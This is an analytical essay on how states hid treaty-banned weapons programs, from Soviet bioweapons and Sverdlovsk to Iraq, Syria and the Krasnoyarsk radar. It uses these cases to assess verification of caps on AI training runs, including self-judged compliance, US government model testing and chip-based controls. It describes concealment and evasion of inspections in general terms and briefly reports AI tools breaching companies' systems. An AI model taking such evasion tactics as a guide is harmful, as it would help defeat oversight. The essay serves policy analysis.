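The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928. According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), Soviet leaders approved a huge expansion at the end of 1971, around the time their diplomats were settling the text of a treaty to ban such weapons. The treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, made the program illegal when it came into force in 1975. Britain's first draft included on-site checks, but the Americans and Soviets took them out. The program is therefore better evidence of what a state can hide from foreign intelligence agencies than of how well inspectors can watch a state project.

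In 1973 the Soviet government set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation with just under 40 facilities. Many of them also made medicines and veterinary products for sale at home and abroad, which gave them an innocent explanation for their staff and equipment. The Defence Ministry funded Biopreparat, supervised its work and supplied most of its employees. *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* (Smithson, 2025), based partly on interviews with more than 100 Soviet weapons scientists, puts the whole bioweapons program's staff at about 65,000, with roughly 30,000 of them at Biopreparat.

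Most of these people did not know what they were part of. Smithson describes four levels of secrecy. At the first, managers gave newcomers an ordinary research topic and told them not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories. At the second, managers told scientists that they were working on weapons, but only to defend the country against an aggressive American program. At the third, scientists learned that the work was offensive, and at the fourth, they learned how some of the specific weapons projects fitted together. Many of the people in the program lived in closed cities that did not appear on maps, and the KGB, the security service, watched them constantly.

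The claim about an American program was false, since the United States had given up its offensive program in 1969. But American intelligence had helped spread the claim through a double agent, who told Moscow until 1971 that the offensive work continued in secret. Leitenberg, who later interviewed Soviet officials and scientists, concluded that this disinformation did not influence the Soviet decision to break the treaty.

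Satellites photographed many of the sites but revealed little about what was inside. At Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, the buildings' exteriors gave no sign of the enormous factory they held. By the 1980s, American intelligence agencies had linked at least seven military facilities to the program and identified the council that oversaw it, but the CIA's head of arms control later said that the agencies' estimates never had much credibility because they had gone beyond the evidence too often.

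### The Sverdlovsk outbreak

In April 1979, maintenance staff at a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk (now Yekaterinburg) failed to replace a filter, and anthrax spores escaped over part of the city. At least 68 people died, according to *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001). The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, which was plausible because anthrax occurred naturally in the region. The city was closed to foreigners, so they could not check.

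When rumours reached the West that autumn, American analysts went back to satellite images from the spring and found what looked like roadblocks and decontamination trucks near the laboratory. The CIA consulted Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, who doubted that the evidence pointed to a leak. In 1988 Meselson arranged for Soviet scientists to present their account and some autopsy data in the United States, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

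Russia let Meselson's team into Sverdlovsk in 1992. The team worked out where the victims had been and compared those places with the wind direction. Meselson and colleagues reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. By controlling the city and the medical records, the Soviet government had kept a competent and independent scientist from the truth for more than a decade.

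Boris Yeltsin, the region's Communist Party chief at the time, later said that the head of the KGB had ordered the facility scrapped after the accident, but that the laboratories had moved elsewhere and continued their work. In 1998 a Russian general was still denying the leak. He told a newspaper that his computer analysis pointed to a plot to discredit the laboratory.

### Who knew the truth in Moscow?

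Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989. He was the most senior person to have left the program. If the workforce had stayed near 65,000 since 1975, that would be one senior defection in more than 900,000 person-years of work. At the same rate, a secret AI project with 2,000 staff would have one about every 450 years. A modern AI researcher would probably find it easier to talk than a Soviet scientist did, especially in the United States, but the estimate is still a reason not to assume that big secrets come out quickly.

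The defection started an argument in Moscow about how much to admit. Hoffman (2010) published internal papers from that argument in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*. In January 1990 the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the Sverdlovsk accident was under investigation and offering to exchange some information. The defence minister objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. The Foreign Ministry backed down the next day. Two Communist Party officials complained that the deputy foreign minister had "no right to disclose" such information even to the colleagues who received his draft.

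The American and British ambassadors protested formally in May 1990. The following day, the Politburo member who oversaw the arms industry sent the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, a misleading history of the program. That August, the foreign minister's talking points for a meeting with his American counterpart included the sentence "We have no biological weapons."

Researchers disagree about how much Gorbachev knew. Hoffman thinks his role before May 1990 is unclear, whereas Smithson writes that he approved a five-year plan for the program in 1987. Leitenberg is certain that Gorbachev knew about the program when he denied it to Western leaders, but also found that military officials habitually lied to him and the rest of the Politburo. Between May 1990 and July 1991, Western leaders and diplomats pressed Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times to close the program, without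 success.

This weakens the premise that a rival can hold one chain of command accountable. Washington and London knew to blame Gorbachev, but doing so did not get them a truthful account, and he may not have been able to give a complete one.

### The visits of 1991 to 1994

Gorbachev invited American and British experts to visit, and in January 1991 they saw four Biopreparat institutes. David Kelly, a British microbiologist who took part in all the visits, reported that the two sides first had to negotiate which sites the team would see, for how long and under what conditions, and that the hosts used the delay to remove evidence and prepare cover stories (Kelly, 2002). Smithson reports that the Politburo had agreed to show only sites that staff had cleaned up, and that Gorbachev had ordered the weapons work to resume afterwards.

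At one institute, the hosts claimed that important laboratories were under quarantine to keep the visitors out. At another, technical staff admitted to research on smallpox, but senior officials then contradicted them. The visitors left more suspicious than when they arrived. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who had taken part on the Soviet side, defected to the United States in 1992 and confirmed that the hosts had deceived them.

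Yeltsin, by then president of Russia, admitted the violation in early 1992 and promised to end it. That September, Russia agreed with the United States and Britain to allow visits to non-military biological sites at any time and to negotiate access to military ones. The visitors went to two sites in October 1993 and two more in January 1994. Two of the plants shared their land with other suspicious organisations, but Russia insisted on defining a site by its legal boundaries, so the visitors could see a neighbouring organisation only if they gave up another visit. A state could limit inspections of a data centre in the same way by putting half of it under a separate agency.

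The teams found evidence of earlier weapons work, such as hardened production buildings, but no conclusive proof. They never got into the military laboratories, and the talks had collapsed by 1996. Yeltsin kept many of the people who had run the program in their posts. American and European funders later paid to convert the civilian plants and got enough access to show that those plants were doing legitimate work. Leitenberg wrote in 2014 that the three main military laboratories were still closed to outsiders.

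Russia also demanded visits in return, including two to Pfizer sites. Pfizer agreed only after Vice President Al Gore intervened. Kelly noticed that the Russian sites, which were government facilities, had clearly prepared for visits at short notice, while the visits to American private industry were closer to genuine surprises. Evans Medical, a private company in Liverpool, handled its Russian visitors comfortably with help from British officials.

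This is one of the few direct comparisons of state and private hosts under the same agreement, and it favours the private ones. But the sample is small, and the comparison is unfair because the companies had only trade secrets to protect, while the Russian government was hiding a weapons program.

### Four other violations

Iraq joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969 and let the IAEA inspect its declared nuclear material. During the 1980s it built a secret program to enrich uranium for a bomb, partly at the research centre that the inspectors were visiting. They had no right to enter the centre's other buildings. The American-led coalition that attacked Iraq in January 1991 had only two nuclear sites on its first target list. After Iraq's defeat, inspectors with much greater powers identified more than 20, helped by a defector and by documents they seized in Baghdad. The IAEA's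 failure to detect the program earlier led to the Additional Protocol.

Iraq kept its biological weapons program secret for longer, even from those more powerful inspectors. Smithson describes how it turned its main production site into a pesticide factory and made scientists sign a document accepting execution if they talked. Iraq did not admit to producing biological weapons until 1995.

Hiding the Krasnoyarsk radar was much harder, because it was as tall as a large office building. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union to build new early-warning radars only on the edges of their territory, facing outwards. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction deep in Siberia. Moscow said that it was for tracking objects in space, and the Americans disputed this for six years, until the Soviet foreign minister told parliament in October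 1989 that the radar was a clear violation. He said that it had taken the leadership years to learn the whole truth.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after the United States threatened air strikes over a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared 41 facilities at 23 sites, according to Al-Bab (2025), a website on Arab politics. The OPCW confirmed that all the declared chemicals and production plants were destroyed, but it could not confirm that the list was complete. Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons, including sarin in 2017.

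The inspectors made little progress until rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. By then they had resolved only seven of the 26 problems they had raised with Syria's declaration since 2014. By May 2026, with the new government's help, they had visited more than 20 sites and had information about over 100 undeclared sites that might have been involved in the weapons program, according to the OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026). That month they found undeclared bombs and rockets, which *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?* (Abdulghany, 2026) puts at more than 70 in total. The new government's representative told the UN Security Council that the government had also handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents, according to Arms Control Today's *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered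 in Syria* (2026). In the same debate, Russia, Assad's former ally, disputed the findings and accused the OPCW of assigning blame before it had investigated, according to the United Nations.

Problems have remained even under a cooperative government. Someone removed 75 undeclared cylinders from a site near Aleppo after Syria had told the OPCW about them, and the army opened an investigation. But Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026) reported that the OPCW confirmed in September that Syria had destroyed at least 42 of the bombs.

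Russia's alleged violation involves much smaller quantities. In September 2017 the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed all of its declared chemical weapons, nearly 40,000 tonnes. Six months later, someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a Soviet-designed nerve agent. They survived, but a local woman later died after handling the discarded poison. In 2020 a related agent nearly killed the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. Britain and its allies hold the Russian state responsible for both attacks, which Russia denies. If they are right, Russia still had a small secret stockpile after the OPCW confirmed the destruction of its declared one.

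| Program | Treaty | Years hidden | Size | Cover | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | Biological Weapons Convention | 1975–1989 | About 65,000 staff | Civilian medicine and farming | A defector |
| Iraqi nuclear weapons | Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | Early 1980s–1991 | Thousands of staff, more than 20 sites | Declared civilian research | Defeat in war, then inspections |
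| Krasnoyarsk radar | Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Until 1983, admitted in 1989 | One very large radar | Tracking objects in space | Satellites |
| Syrian chemical weapons | Chemical Weapons Convention | 2013–2026, though suspected from 2014 | More than 70 munitions found by May 2026 | An incomplete declaration | A change of government |
| Russian nerve agents (alleged) | Chemical Weapons Convention | From 1997, when Russia joined | Unknown | Destruction of the declared stockpile | Attacks in 2018 and 2020 |

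Foreign intelligence agencies suspected several of these programs years earlier but usually lacked evidence strong enough to convince other governments. Routine inspections uncovered none of the five, mainly because inspectors either had no right to visit the relevant sites or had no role under any treaty.

### What a government can do that a company cannot

The Soviet government used powers that no company has to hide the program. It closed cities, censored the press and sent cases involving the program to special courts. It could spread the work across several ministries and pay for it from a secret budget, so that no published accounts showed the total. Its diplomats denied the program abroad, and some may have believed their denials. When foreign experts came, the government decided which sites they would see and had time to prepare those sites.

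A company could try some of this on a smaller scale. It could divide a forbidden training run into innocent-looking tasks and tell each team only about its own. But it would also have to deceive its auditors, its electricity supplier and its government. The government might help it, and the rival would then face a state violation with a private company as the cover. The Soviet Union had no private drug companies, so it created Biopreparat to serve as a cover.

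Most of the governments that hid these programs were dictatorships, so a Chinese national project might be easier to hide than an American one. Congress, the courts and the press would make it harder for an American president to conceal a breach for 14 years, but would not necessarily stop a president from concealing one for less time. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people at its peak and was largely secret from the American public and most of Congress until August 1945, but the Soviet Union knew about it through spies inside the project. A rival with good spies might therefore learn of a breach long before the public did, but might be unable to reveal its evidence without exposing them.

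### When leaders decided to open up

Central control can also make disclosure quick. South Africa secretly built six nuclear weapons, which did not violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty because the country had not joined it. President F. W. de Klerk ended the program after taking office in 1989, had the bombs dismantled, and joined the treaty in 1991. In March 1993 he told parliament what the country had built and invited the IAEA to go wherever it wanted.

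The inspectors used the enrichment plant's daily operating records to estimate how much weapons material it could have made, then compared that with what South Africa had declared. They found no sign that anything was missing. The program's small size and surviving records helped, though South Africa had destroyed many of its weapon design documents before the announcement. South Africa had also been a member of the treaty for almost two years before it admitted to the past program.

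Libya announced in December 2003 that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs, after nine months of secret talks with Britain and the United States. Two months earlier, the two countries had intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Soon after the announcement, American and British teams flew out the most sensitive nuclear equipment and documents. But Muammar Gaddafi left some chemical weapons out of Libya's declaration, and the new government declared them after rebels overthrew him in 2011. People often cite Libya as a model of disclosure, and this seems fair for its nuclear program.

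De Klerk and Gaddafi could each end a weapons program by their own decision, without persuading shareholders or competing firms. This supports the premise that a state controls its own program more fully than it controls companies. Yeltsin is a counterexample. He also ordered a state program to stop, but the officials who ran it obstructed him. The South African and Libyan leaders also had strong reasons to end their countries' isolation. If an AGI project were close to giving its country a decisive advantage, the country's leaders would instead have an incentive to continue it.

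### Private breaches

A. Q. Khan, the best-known private supplier of nuclear technology, ran the Pakistani government's uranium enrichment laboratory. From the late 1980s, he sold centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. His network included businessmen and workshops in several countries, including a Malaysian factory that made parts for Libya. Many of the people involved were in countries whose governments had promised not to help others get nuclear weapons, and those governments failed to stop them. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day. How much Pakistani officials knew remains disputed.

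The network lasted for about 15 years, roughly as long as the Soviet biological program stayed hidden after the treaty came into force. Splitting the work between small companies in different countries helped hide it, because each export looked fairly harmless. This supports the argument that many firms are harder to watch than one program. But all three known customers were states, and the network depended on designs from a state laboratory.

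Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, is a clearer example of a private breach. It built a chemical weapons plant and used sarin in Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, killing more than 20 people in all. Neighbours had complained about fumes, and police had found traces of sarin near the sect's buildings months before the subway attack. The police were slow to act, partly because Japanese officials were cautious about investigating religious groups.

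The Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force, so foreign inspectors had no right to look. But the police raided the sect within two days of understanding what had happened. Japan later declared the plant under the treaty and destroyed it under the OPCW's supervision. The sect had operated for a much shorter time than the Soviet program, and the Japanese government had no reason to protect it afterwards. This would only partly reassure a rival worried about a sudden catastrophe, because the discovery came after people had died.

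### The programs that nobody found

A list of hidden programs leaves out the ones that are still hidden, which makes detection look faster than it is. If secret programs each had a 5% chance of discovery every year, they would take 20 years to discover on average. But a historian looking back 20 years after they had all started could list only the roughly 64% that had been discovered, and those would have taken less than nine years on average.

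The list also leaves out governments that kept their promises, which makes state programs look less trustworthy. Choosing a group of countries before anyone knows whether they cheated would reduce both problems. The eight countries that have declared chemical weapons under the treaty are one such group. At least two, Libya and Syria, left some of their weapons out, and Western governments say that Russia did too. That share is worrying, although countries with secret arsenals were probably not typical. In Libya and Syria, the proof came only after the government had fallen, so the declarations of governments still in power may have undiscovered gaps.

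Counting past violations cannot show that a state is more likely to cheat than a company with the same abilities. Governments have built nearly all nuclear, chemical and biological arsenals, because few private groups had the money or a reason to do it, so most of the big violations were, as expected, by states. Private AI companies are already at the frontier and have commercial reasons to exceed a cap, so they might break an agreement far more often than chemical companies have. The historical cases are more useful for estimating how long a breach might last if a government decided to protect it.

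## When a government judges its own compliance

Most of the governments that ran hidden weapons programs knew they were cheating, but a government can also break an agreement while its lawyers advise that it is complying. Suppose countries A and B have agreed to cap training runs at 10^26 operations. A's national project uses 0.9 × 10^26 operations to train a model and another 0.4 × 10^26 to fine-tune it. If the fine-tuning counts, A has exceeded the cap by 30%. A company would argue that it doesn't count, and an official would decide whether to accept the argument. In a national project, the government that wants the model also decides how to interpret the cap and reports its own compliance to B.

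### How a state reaches a verdict on itself

In the United States, much of this work happens before a program starts. The Pentagon's compliance review groups, which include its policy, legal and weapons-buying offices and the military's Joint Staff, must clear any activity that might raise a question under an arms control treaty. If departments disagree, the National Security Council's staff can bring them together, and the president makes the final decision. The State Department also reports to Congress each year on whether countries, including the United States, Russia and China, are keeping their arms control agreements. It has usually concluded that the United States is in compliance.

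That conclusion may well be right most of the time. The reviewers know more about these programs than any outsider, and they have probably stopped some bad ideas that nobody else heard about. But they all work for the government whose conduct they are judging. A treaty partner gets the government's declarations and its answers to questions, but does not normally see the legal advice or learn when a department disagreed.

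Adding reviewers helps less when they all have the same boss. Suppose three officials each have an independent 50% chance of objecting to a breach. The chance that nobody objects is 12.5%. If there is also a 40% chance that the president wants the model badly enough to silence all three, the chance that nobody objects rises to 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.125, or 47.5%. With ten officials it would still be about 40%, because the president could silence all of them. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why it matters whether someone outside the chain of command can object.

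### Promoting nuclear power while regulating it

In 1954 Congress gave the Atomic Energy Commission, which already made America's nuclear weapons, the additional jobs of encouraging companies to build nuclear power stations and making sure the stations were safe. The two jobs soon conflicted. In 1956 a group of companies wanted to build an experimental reactor, Fermi 1, near Detroit. The commission's own committee of safety experts advised that nobody yet knew enough to be sure the reactor would be safe there. The commission withheld the committee's report and issued a construction permit anyway.

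People and groups outside the commission could object. A senator on the committee that oversaw it complained publicly, and trade unions sued. The unions won in the appeals court but lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. Five years later, some of the reactor's fuel melted, but nobody was hurt. The objections did lead Congress, in 1957, to require the safety committee to review licence applications and to make its reports on them public.

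The conflict of interest lasted much longer. In the early 1970s, engineers from the commission's own laboratories said at public hearings that they doubted emergency cooling systems would work. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave its regulatory work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). Ending the conflict took 20 years, even though the plants were commercial and their critics could sue.

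Congress left the agency that made nuclear weapons to oversee the safety of its own plants instead of putting them under the NRC. That agency became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. In June 1989, FBI and Environmental Protection Agency agents raided Rocky Flats, a plant near Denver that made plutonium parts for warheads, and the contractor that ran it later pleaded guilty to environmental crimes. By then Congress had created the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board to monitor such plants. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that the department must give the board access and respond to its recommendations but does not have to accept them.

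A secret national AGI project would have more in common with Rocky Flats, a government nuclear weapons plant, than with a nuclear power station. Congress might well set up a strong regulator for commercial AI and then exempt the project.

### A new reading of an old treaty

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 banned the development and testing of missile defences based in space. It defined a missile defence system as "currently consisting of" interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars. The usual reading was that these were examples, so the ban also covered anything that might replace them, such as lasers. By 1985 the Reagan administration was working on a missile defence program that might need to test such weapons. That October, the president's national security adviser announced on television that the treaty allowed these tests.

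The argument had come from Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser, who thought the definition covered only the technology of 1972. A statement attached to the treaty separately covered systems based on "other physical principles", and he read it as restricting their deployment but not their testing. Gerard Smith, who had led the American negotiators, publicly disagreed, as did most of his former colleagues. American allies also complained. About a week after the announcement, Secretary of State George Shultz said that the new reading was fully justified but that the program would keep to the old one.

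The administration still claimed the right to change its mind. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, reviewed the secret negotiating record and the Senate's 1972 debates. He concluded in March 1987 that the Nixon administration had presented the traditional reading when it asked for the Senate's approval. Later that year, Congress limited the program's money to tests allowed under that reading. When the Senate approved the 1987 INF Treaty in May 1988, it attached a condition that no president could adopt a new interpretation of it without the Senate's approval or a new law. The Clinton administration formally returned to the traditional reading in 1993.

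This was the most successful objection in the three cases. The Soviet Union also protested and could raise the matter in the treaty's joint commission, but the commission had no judge to settle it. Moscow was also defending its Krasnoyarsk radar at the time with a generous reading of the same treaty. The Senate had more leverage because it controlled the money. It also had a public treaty text and a record of what officials had told it in 1972, and it knew which tests the administration wanted to run. Senators would have less to work with if a president made an AI agreement without seeking their approval, or if the disputed training run was secret.

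An AI agreement could easily run into a similar argument. If it defined computing power by listing the chips in use in 2026, a government lawyer might argue a few years later that a new type of chip was not covered. Negotiators could reduce this risk by writing the agreement to cover any new hardware until both countries agreed otherwise.

### Secret biodefence projects

In September 2001, New York Times journalists Judith Miller, Stephen Engelberg and William Broad revealed several secret American projects. The CIA had built and tested a model of a small Soviet bomb designed to spread germs. A Pentagon agency had built a small germ factory in Nevada from commercial equipment to find out whether terrorists could do the same without anyone noticing. The Defense Intelligence Agency was planning to make a strain of anthrax like one that Russian scientists had reportedly engineered to defeat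 vaccines.

The Biological Weapons Convention lets countries keep germs for protective purposes. A separate clause bans weapons and equipment designed to deliver germs "for hostile purposes", with no exception for defence. Some officials in the Clinton administration worried that the CIA's bomb violated this clause. Lawyers at the CIA and the White House decided that the work was defensive and therefore legal.

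Other members of the treaty could not object because they did not know about the projects. Members had agreed to report their biodefence work to one another every year, but the American reports left these projects out. Officials who had doubts objected inside the government and lost the argument. The newspaper story made the dispute public six weeks after the United States had rejected an inspection protocol for the treaty. But the attacks of 11 September came a week after the story, followed by letters containing anthrax, and interest in the legal question faded. No country made a formal complaint to the UN Security Council.

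The lawyers may have been right, at least about the factory, which produced only harmless microbes. But their argument depended on the government's purpose, which a partner has no good way to check. Some Soviet weapons scientists had also believed they were only defending their country. If an AI agreement let A train forbidden models to study defences against them, B would have to take A's word for what the models were for.

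### Who tests American models?

The US government has no cap on training runs to interpret yet, but it tests private companies' models. The main civilian tester has been the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small part of the Commerce Department. In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in addition to its existing ones with OpenAI and Anthropic. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and developers often removed safeguards to allow more thorough testing, according to Digital Watch's *CAISI expands frontier AI testing with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI*. The department soon took down a web page announcing the new agreements, The Cairo Review noted.

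On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that gave security agencies the leading role. The order, published by the White House as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directs the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to be "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release such a model to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order does not authorize a licensing requirement. Defense One (2026) reported in August that the NSA's director consults other agencies when deciding which models are covered, but all of these agencies belong to the same executive branch.

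The Cairo Review called this "state access without formal state control". It also reported that several AI executives now believed the government expected early access, even though the order described it as voluntary. The tests are also narrow. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* described a shift from safety, including whether AI is aligned with human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. A model could do well on these tests even if its training run had broken an agreement.

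The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticised the arrangement because the NSA's director helps set the standard and then decides whether a model meets it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. The NSA also has a conflict of interest, because it wants the best hacking model and also judges whether a model is too good at hacking. According to press reports cited by the Cairo Review, the agency was using Anthropic's Mythos model to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks.

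Outsiders have learned little about how the tests work. The administration finished designing them in August, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. Rozen's *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (2026) reported that the official gave no immediate details of the metrics or of how the government would report the results. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for the documents and received 132 pages, but Marcus, in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026), found almost everything of interest blacked out. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the government then reached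 an agreement with the group but still declined to produce key documents.

CAISI stopped publishing its findings. In a letter of 26 June, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it publish again (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement but thought that open research helped American developers, and he cited CAISI's public reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models. In November the center was still not publishing. It had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and no permanent leader. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026) cites former officials who said that the White House had asked the center's staff to report to it informally. A month earlier, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, 2026) described a reported plan to move three of the center's senior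 officials there. Some hope that being closer to the president will increase the center's budget, which is now $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Others worry that officials will soften its findings.

### If the tester and the developer had the same employer

At present, a company can publicly object to the government's verdict, as Anthropic did when officials restricted Fable 5. It can also refuse to hand over a model. Each side can gain by revealing the other's mistakes, so the public sometimes learns about a dispute even when the tests are secret.

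A national project would remove most of that. The NSA's director and the project's director would both answer to the president, who could settle their disagreement privately. The June order would also apply to fewer models, because its 30-day period comes before a developer releases a model to trusted partners, and a state project might use its best models inside the government without ever releasing them.

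Congress, the courts, inspectors general and journalists could still investigate. They have exposed government wrongdoing before, including in secret programs, but they first need to hear about it. A rival would have less information than it does now, when American companies publish at least some of their own test results.

### A separate regulator

Hastings-Woodhouse's proposed board, which could block training runs, would be closer to a real regulator than the safety board for weapons plants is. The project's engineers would have to persuade the board that a model was safe before training it, after training it, and before using it internally. The board would need a supermajority to let them continue. Hastings-Woodhouse compares the board with the NRC, which sets binding rules for 54 nuclear power plants and has nearly 3,000 staff.

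The board would judge technical safety and leave negotiations with adversaries to others. If it were also to rule on treaty compliance, Congress would have to add that to the board's duties and protect the board's members from dismissal. Protecting them may be difficult. In June 2025 President Trump fired an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause. The board would also need its own measurements, since it could hardly enforce a cap using figures the project supplied.

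### Legislators and auditors

Legislators who know about a problem and control the money, as in the missile defence dispute, can do more than one senator can do by asking, as in Budd's letter. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* describes bills that would go further, including one for independent audits of frontier systems and another that would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional leaders about AI incidents. It also suggests that officials keep their detailed tests secret but publish the thresholds that trigger a review, as they already do for the processor speeds in export controls. Publishing the thresholds would be even more useful in a treaty, because B could at least see which rule A was applying to itself.

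A special inspector general could inspect the project for Congress. Under existing law, inspectors general can see agency records, demand information and hear from whistleblowers. The Pentagon's inspector general reports to Congress twice a year, and the public gets a version without the secrets within 60 days. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that ordinary inspectors have enough technical expertise for AI and would set up a specialised team. Even a very good team would report to American legislators, who might decide that telling China about a breach was not in the national interest. An overseer can also come to share the enthusiasm of the people it oversees. The congressional committee that oversaw the Atomic Energy Commission was itself keen on nuclear power.

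### Inspectors and evaluators from outside

An international inspectorate is the only one of these remedies in which the people checking A do not work for A. Its inspectors could report facts and leave a council of member countries to judge whether A has broken the agreement, as chemical weapons inspectors do. That would help when A and B disagree about how many operations a training run used, but less when they disagree about whether fine-tuning counts, unless they had also agreed on someone to settle questions of interpretation. The missile defence treaty gave no one that role, and two superpowers might not accept such an arbiter now.

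Embedded evaluators like those at Anthropic would see more than a visiting inspector would. But in a state project, they would need security clearances from the government they were evaluating, and it could withdraw the clearance of anyone who became inconvenient. They would probably also need permission to tell outsiders what they had found.

The Federation of American Scientists proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to assess models. These centres are a sensible choice for checking private developers because they already have secure buildings and technical staff, and they don't depend on AI companies for money. But if the Pentagon ran the national project, it would be paying for both the model and the assessment, so the centres would no longer be independent of the developer.

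### A laboratory for verification

Hastings-Woodhouse also proposes a "designated verification project" to develop ways to check whether countries were obeying an agreement to limit AI. The government would put it in one of the Department of Energy's national laboratories, possibly Sandia, which already works on remote sensing. The project's researchers might study how to detect a forbidden training run from its energy use, or how to find an undeclared data centre.

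They would also work on controls built into AI chips. One version would stop a chip from running without a valid licence, and another would limit how many chips could work together. More ambitious devices could enforce a range of rules agreed by several countries and refuse forbidden computations. Hastings-Woodhouse cites an estimate that convincing prototypes of these devices would take about 18 months of concerted work. The government would bring in Nvidia under a defence contract.

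The verification project would sit outside the core AGI project. Its staff would not need to know how the most powerful models worked, so they could have lower security clearances and collaborate with foreign researchers. For a rival, this separation is the proposal's most useful feature. B is unlikely to trust a meter that A designed in secret, but B's engineers could help design one and take it apart themselves. The government could also start this work while companies still ran frontier development.

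Better meters would leave a government less to dispute when it judges its own compliance. If a meter that both countries trusted recorded 1.3 × 10^26 operations, A's lawyers could still claim that the fine-tuning was exempt, but they could not deny that it happened. The verification project would have no power to rule on the exemption. It might not be very independent either, since the Department of Energy is also a plausible home for a national AGI project, and the same energy secretary could then control both budgets.

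Hastings-Woodhouse thinks that if the project paused because of a catastrophic risk, the United States should tell China, ideally with evidence that China could verify. The proposal has no similar plan for cases where American officials conclude that their own project has broken an agreement. A treaty could require them to report the violation within a fixed number of days, and could make a late report a separate breach.

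### Companies judge themselves too

Supporters of a national project can fairly reply that private developers have the same conflict of interest. A company writes its own safety policy, decides whether its model has crossed a danger threshold, and earns money if it decides the model has not. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's policy let it lower its safeguards if a less cautious competitor was getting ahead. A single state project could set one threshold without worrying about domestic competitors. In September Trump asked the leading companies to do "tremendous self-policing", and ABC News reported that his administration had not explained how it would monitor them.

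Government testing could correct some of this. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) assessed a proposal to make CAISI's evaluations mandatory before release. It warned that the evaluators could not block a model, and that a developer could go ahead if the evaluators missed their deadline. But it also suggested that, with only about five frontier labs to cover, a government-run assessment could be faster and more independent than building a new industry of private assessors. The government would lose that independence if it owned the labs.

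Private developers can also face other critics, as when the evaluator METR publicly disputed one of Anthropic's risk reports in November. B would still have no independent verdict on A, because A's government would decide whether its own supervision of the companies had satisfied the treaty, and it might protect a company whose models its spy agencies used. However, the government could admit that a company had exceeded the cap, fine the company and present the case to B as evidence that its laws worked. If its own project exceeded the cap, admitting it would mean telling B that the government itself had broken its commitment.

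## Exchanges between rival weapons laboratories

Engineers from two rival countries might agree on how to measure something even when their governments' lawyers cannot settle on a rule. From 1988, American nuclear weapons scientists worked with Soviet, Russian and Chinese colleagues on measuring equipment and nuclear security. Governments owned all of their laboratories, so these exchanges are the best available test of the premise that rival state programs can deal with each other as equals. But the first Americans to put monitoring equipment near the main Soviet nuclear test site worked for a private environmental group.

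### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

American and Soviet scientists had held quiet discussions since the first Pugwash conference on science and world affairs in 1957, according to *Arms Control Physics*, by the American physicist Frank von Hippel. In October 1985, two months after Mikhail Gorbachev suspended Soviet nuclear tests, Evgeny Velikhov, a vice president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, made von Hippel a surprising offer to let foreigners set up seismometers around the test site in Kazakhstan. Seismometers record ground vibrations, so they can detect a secret underground explosion.

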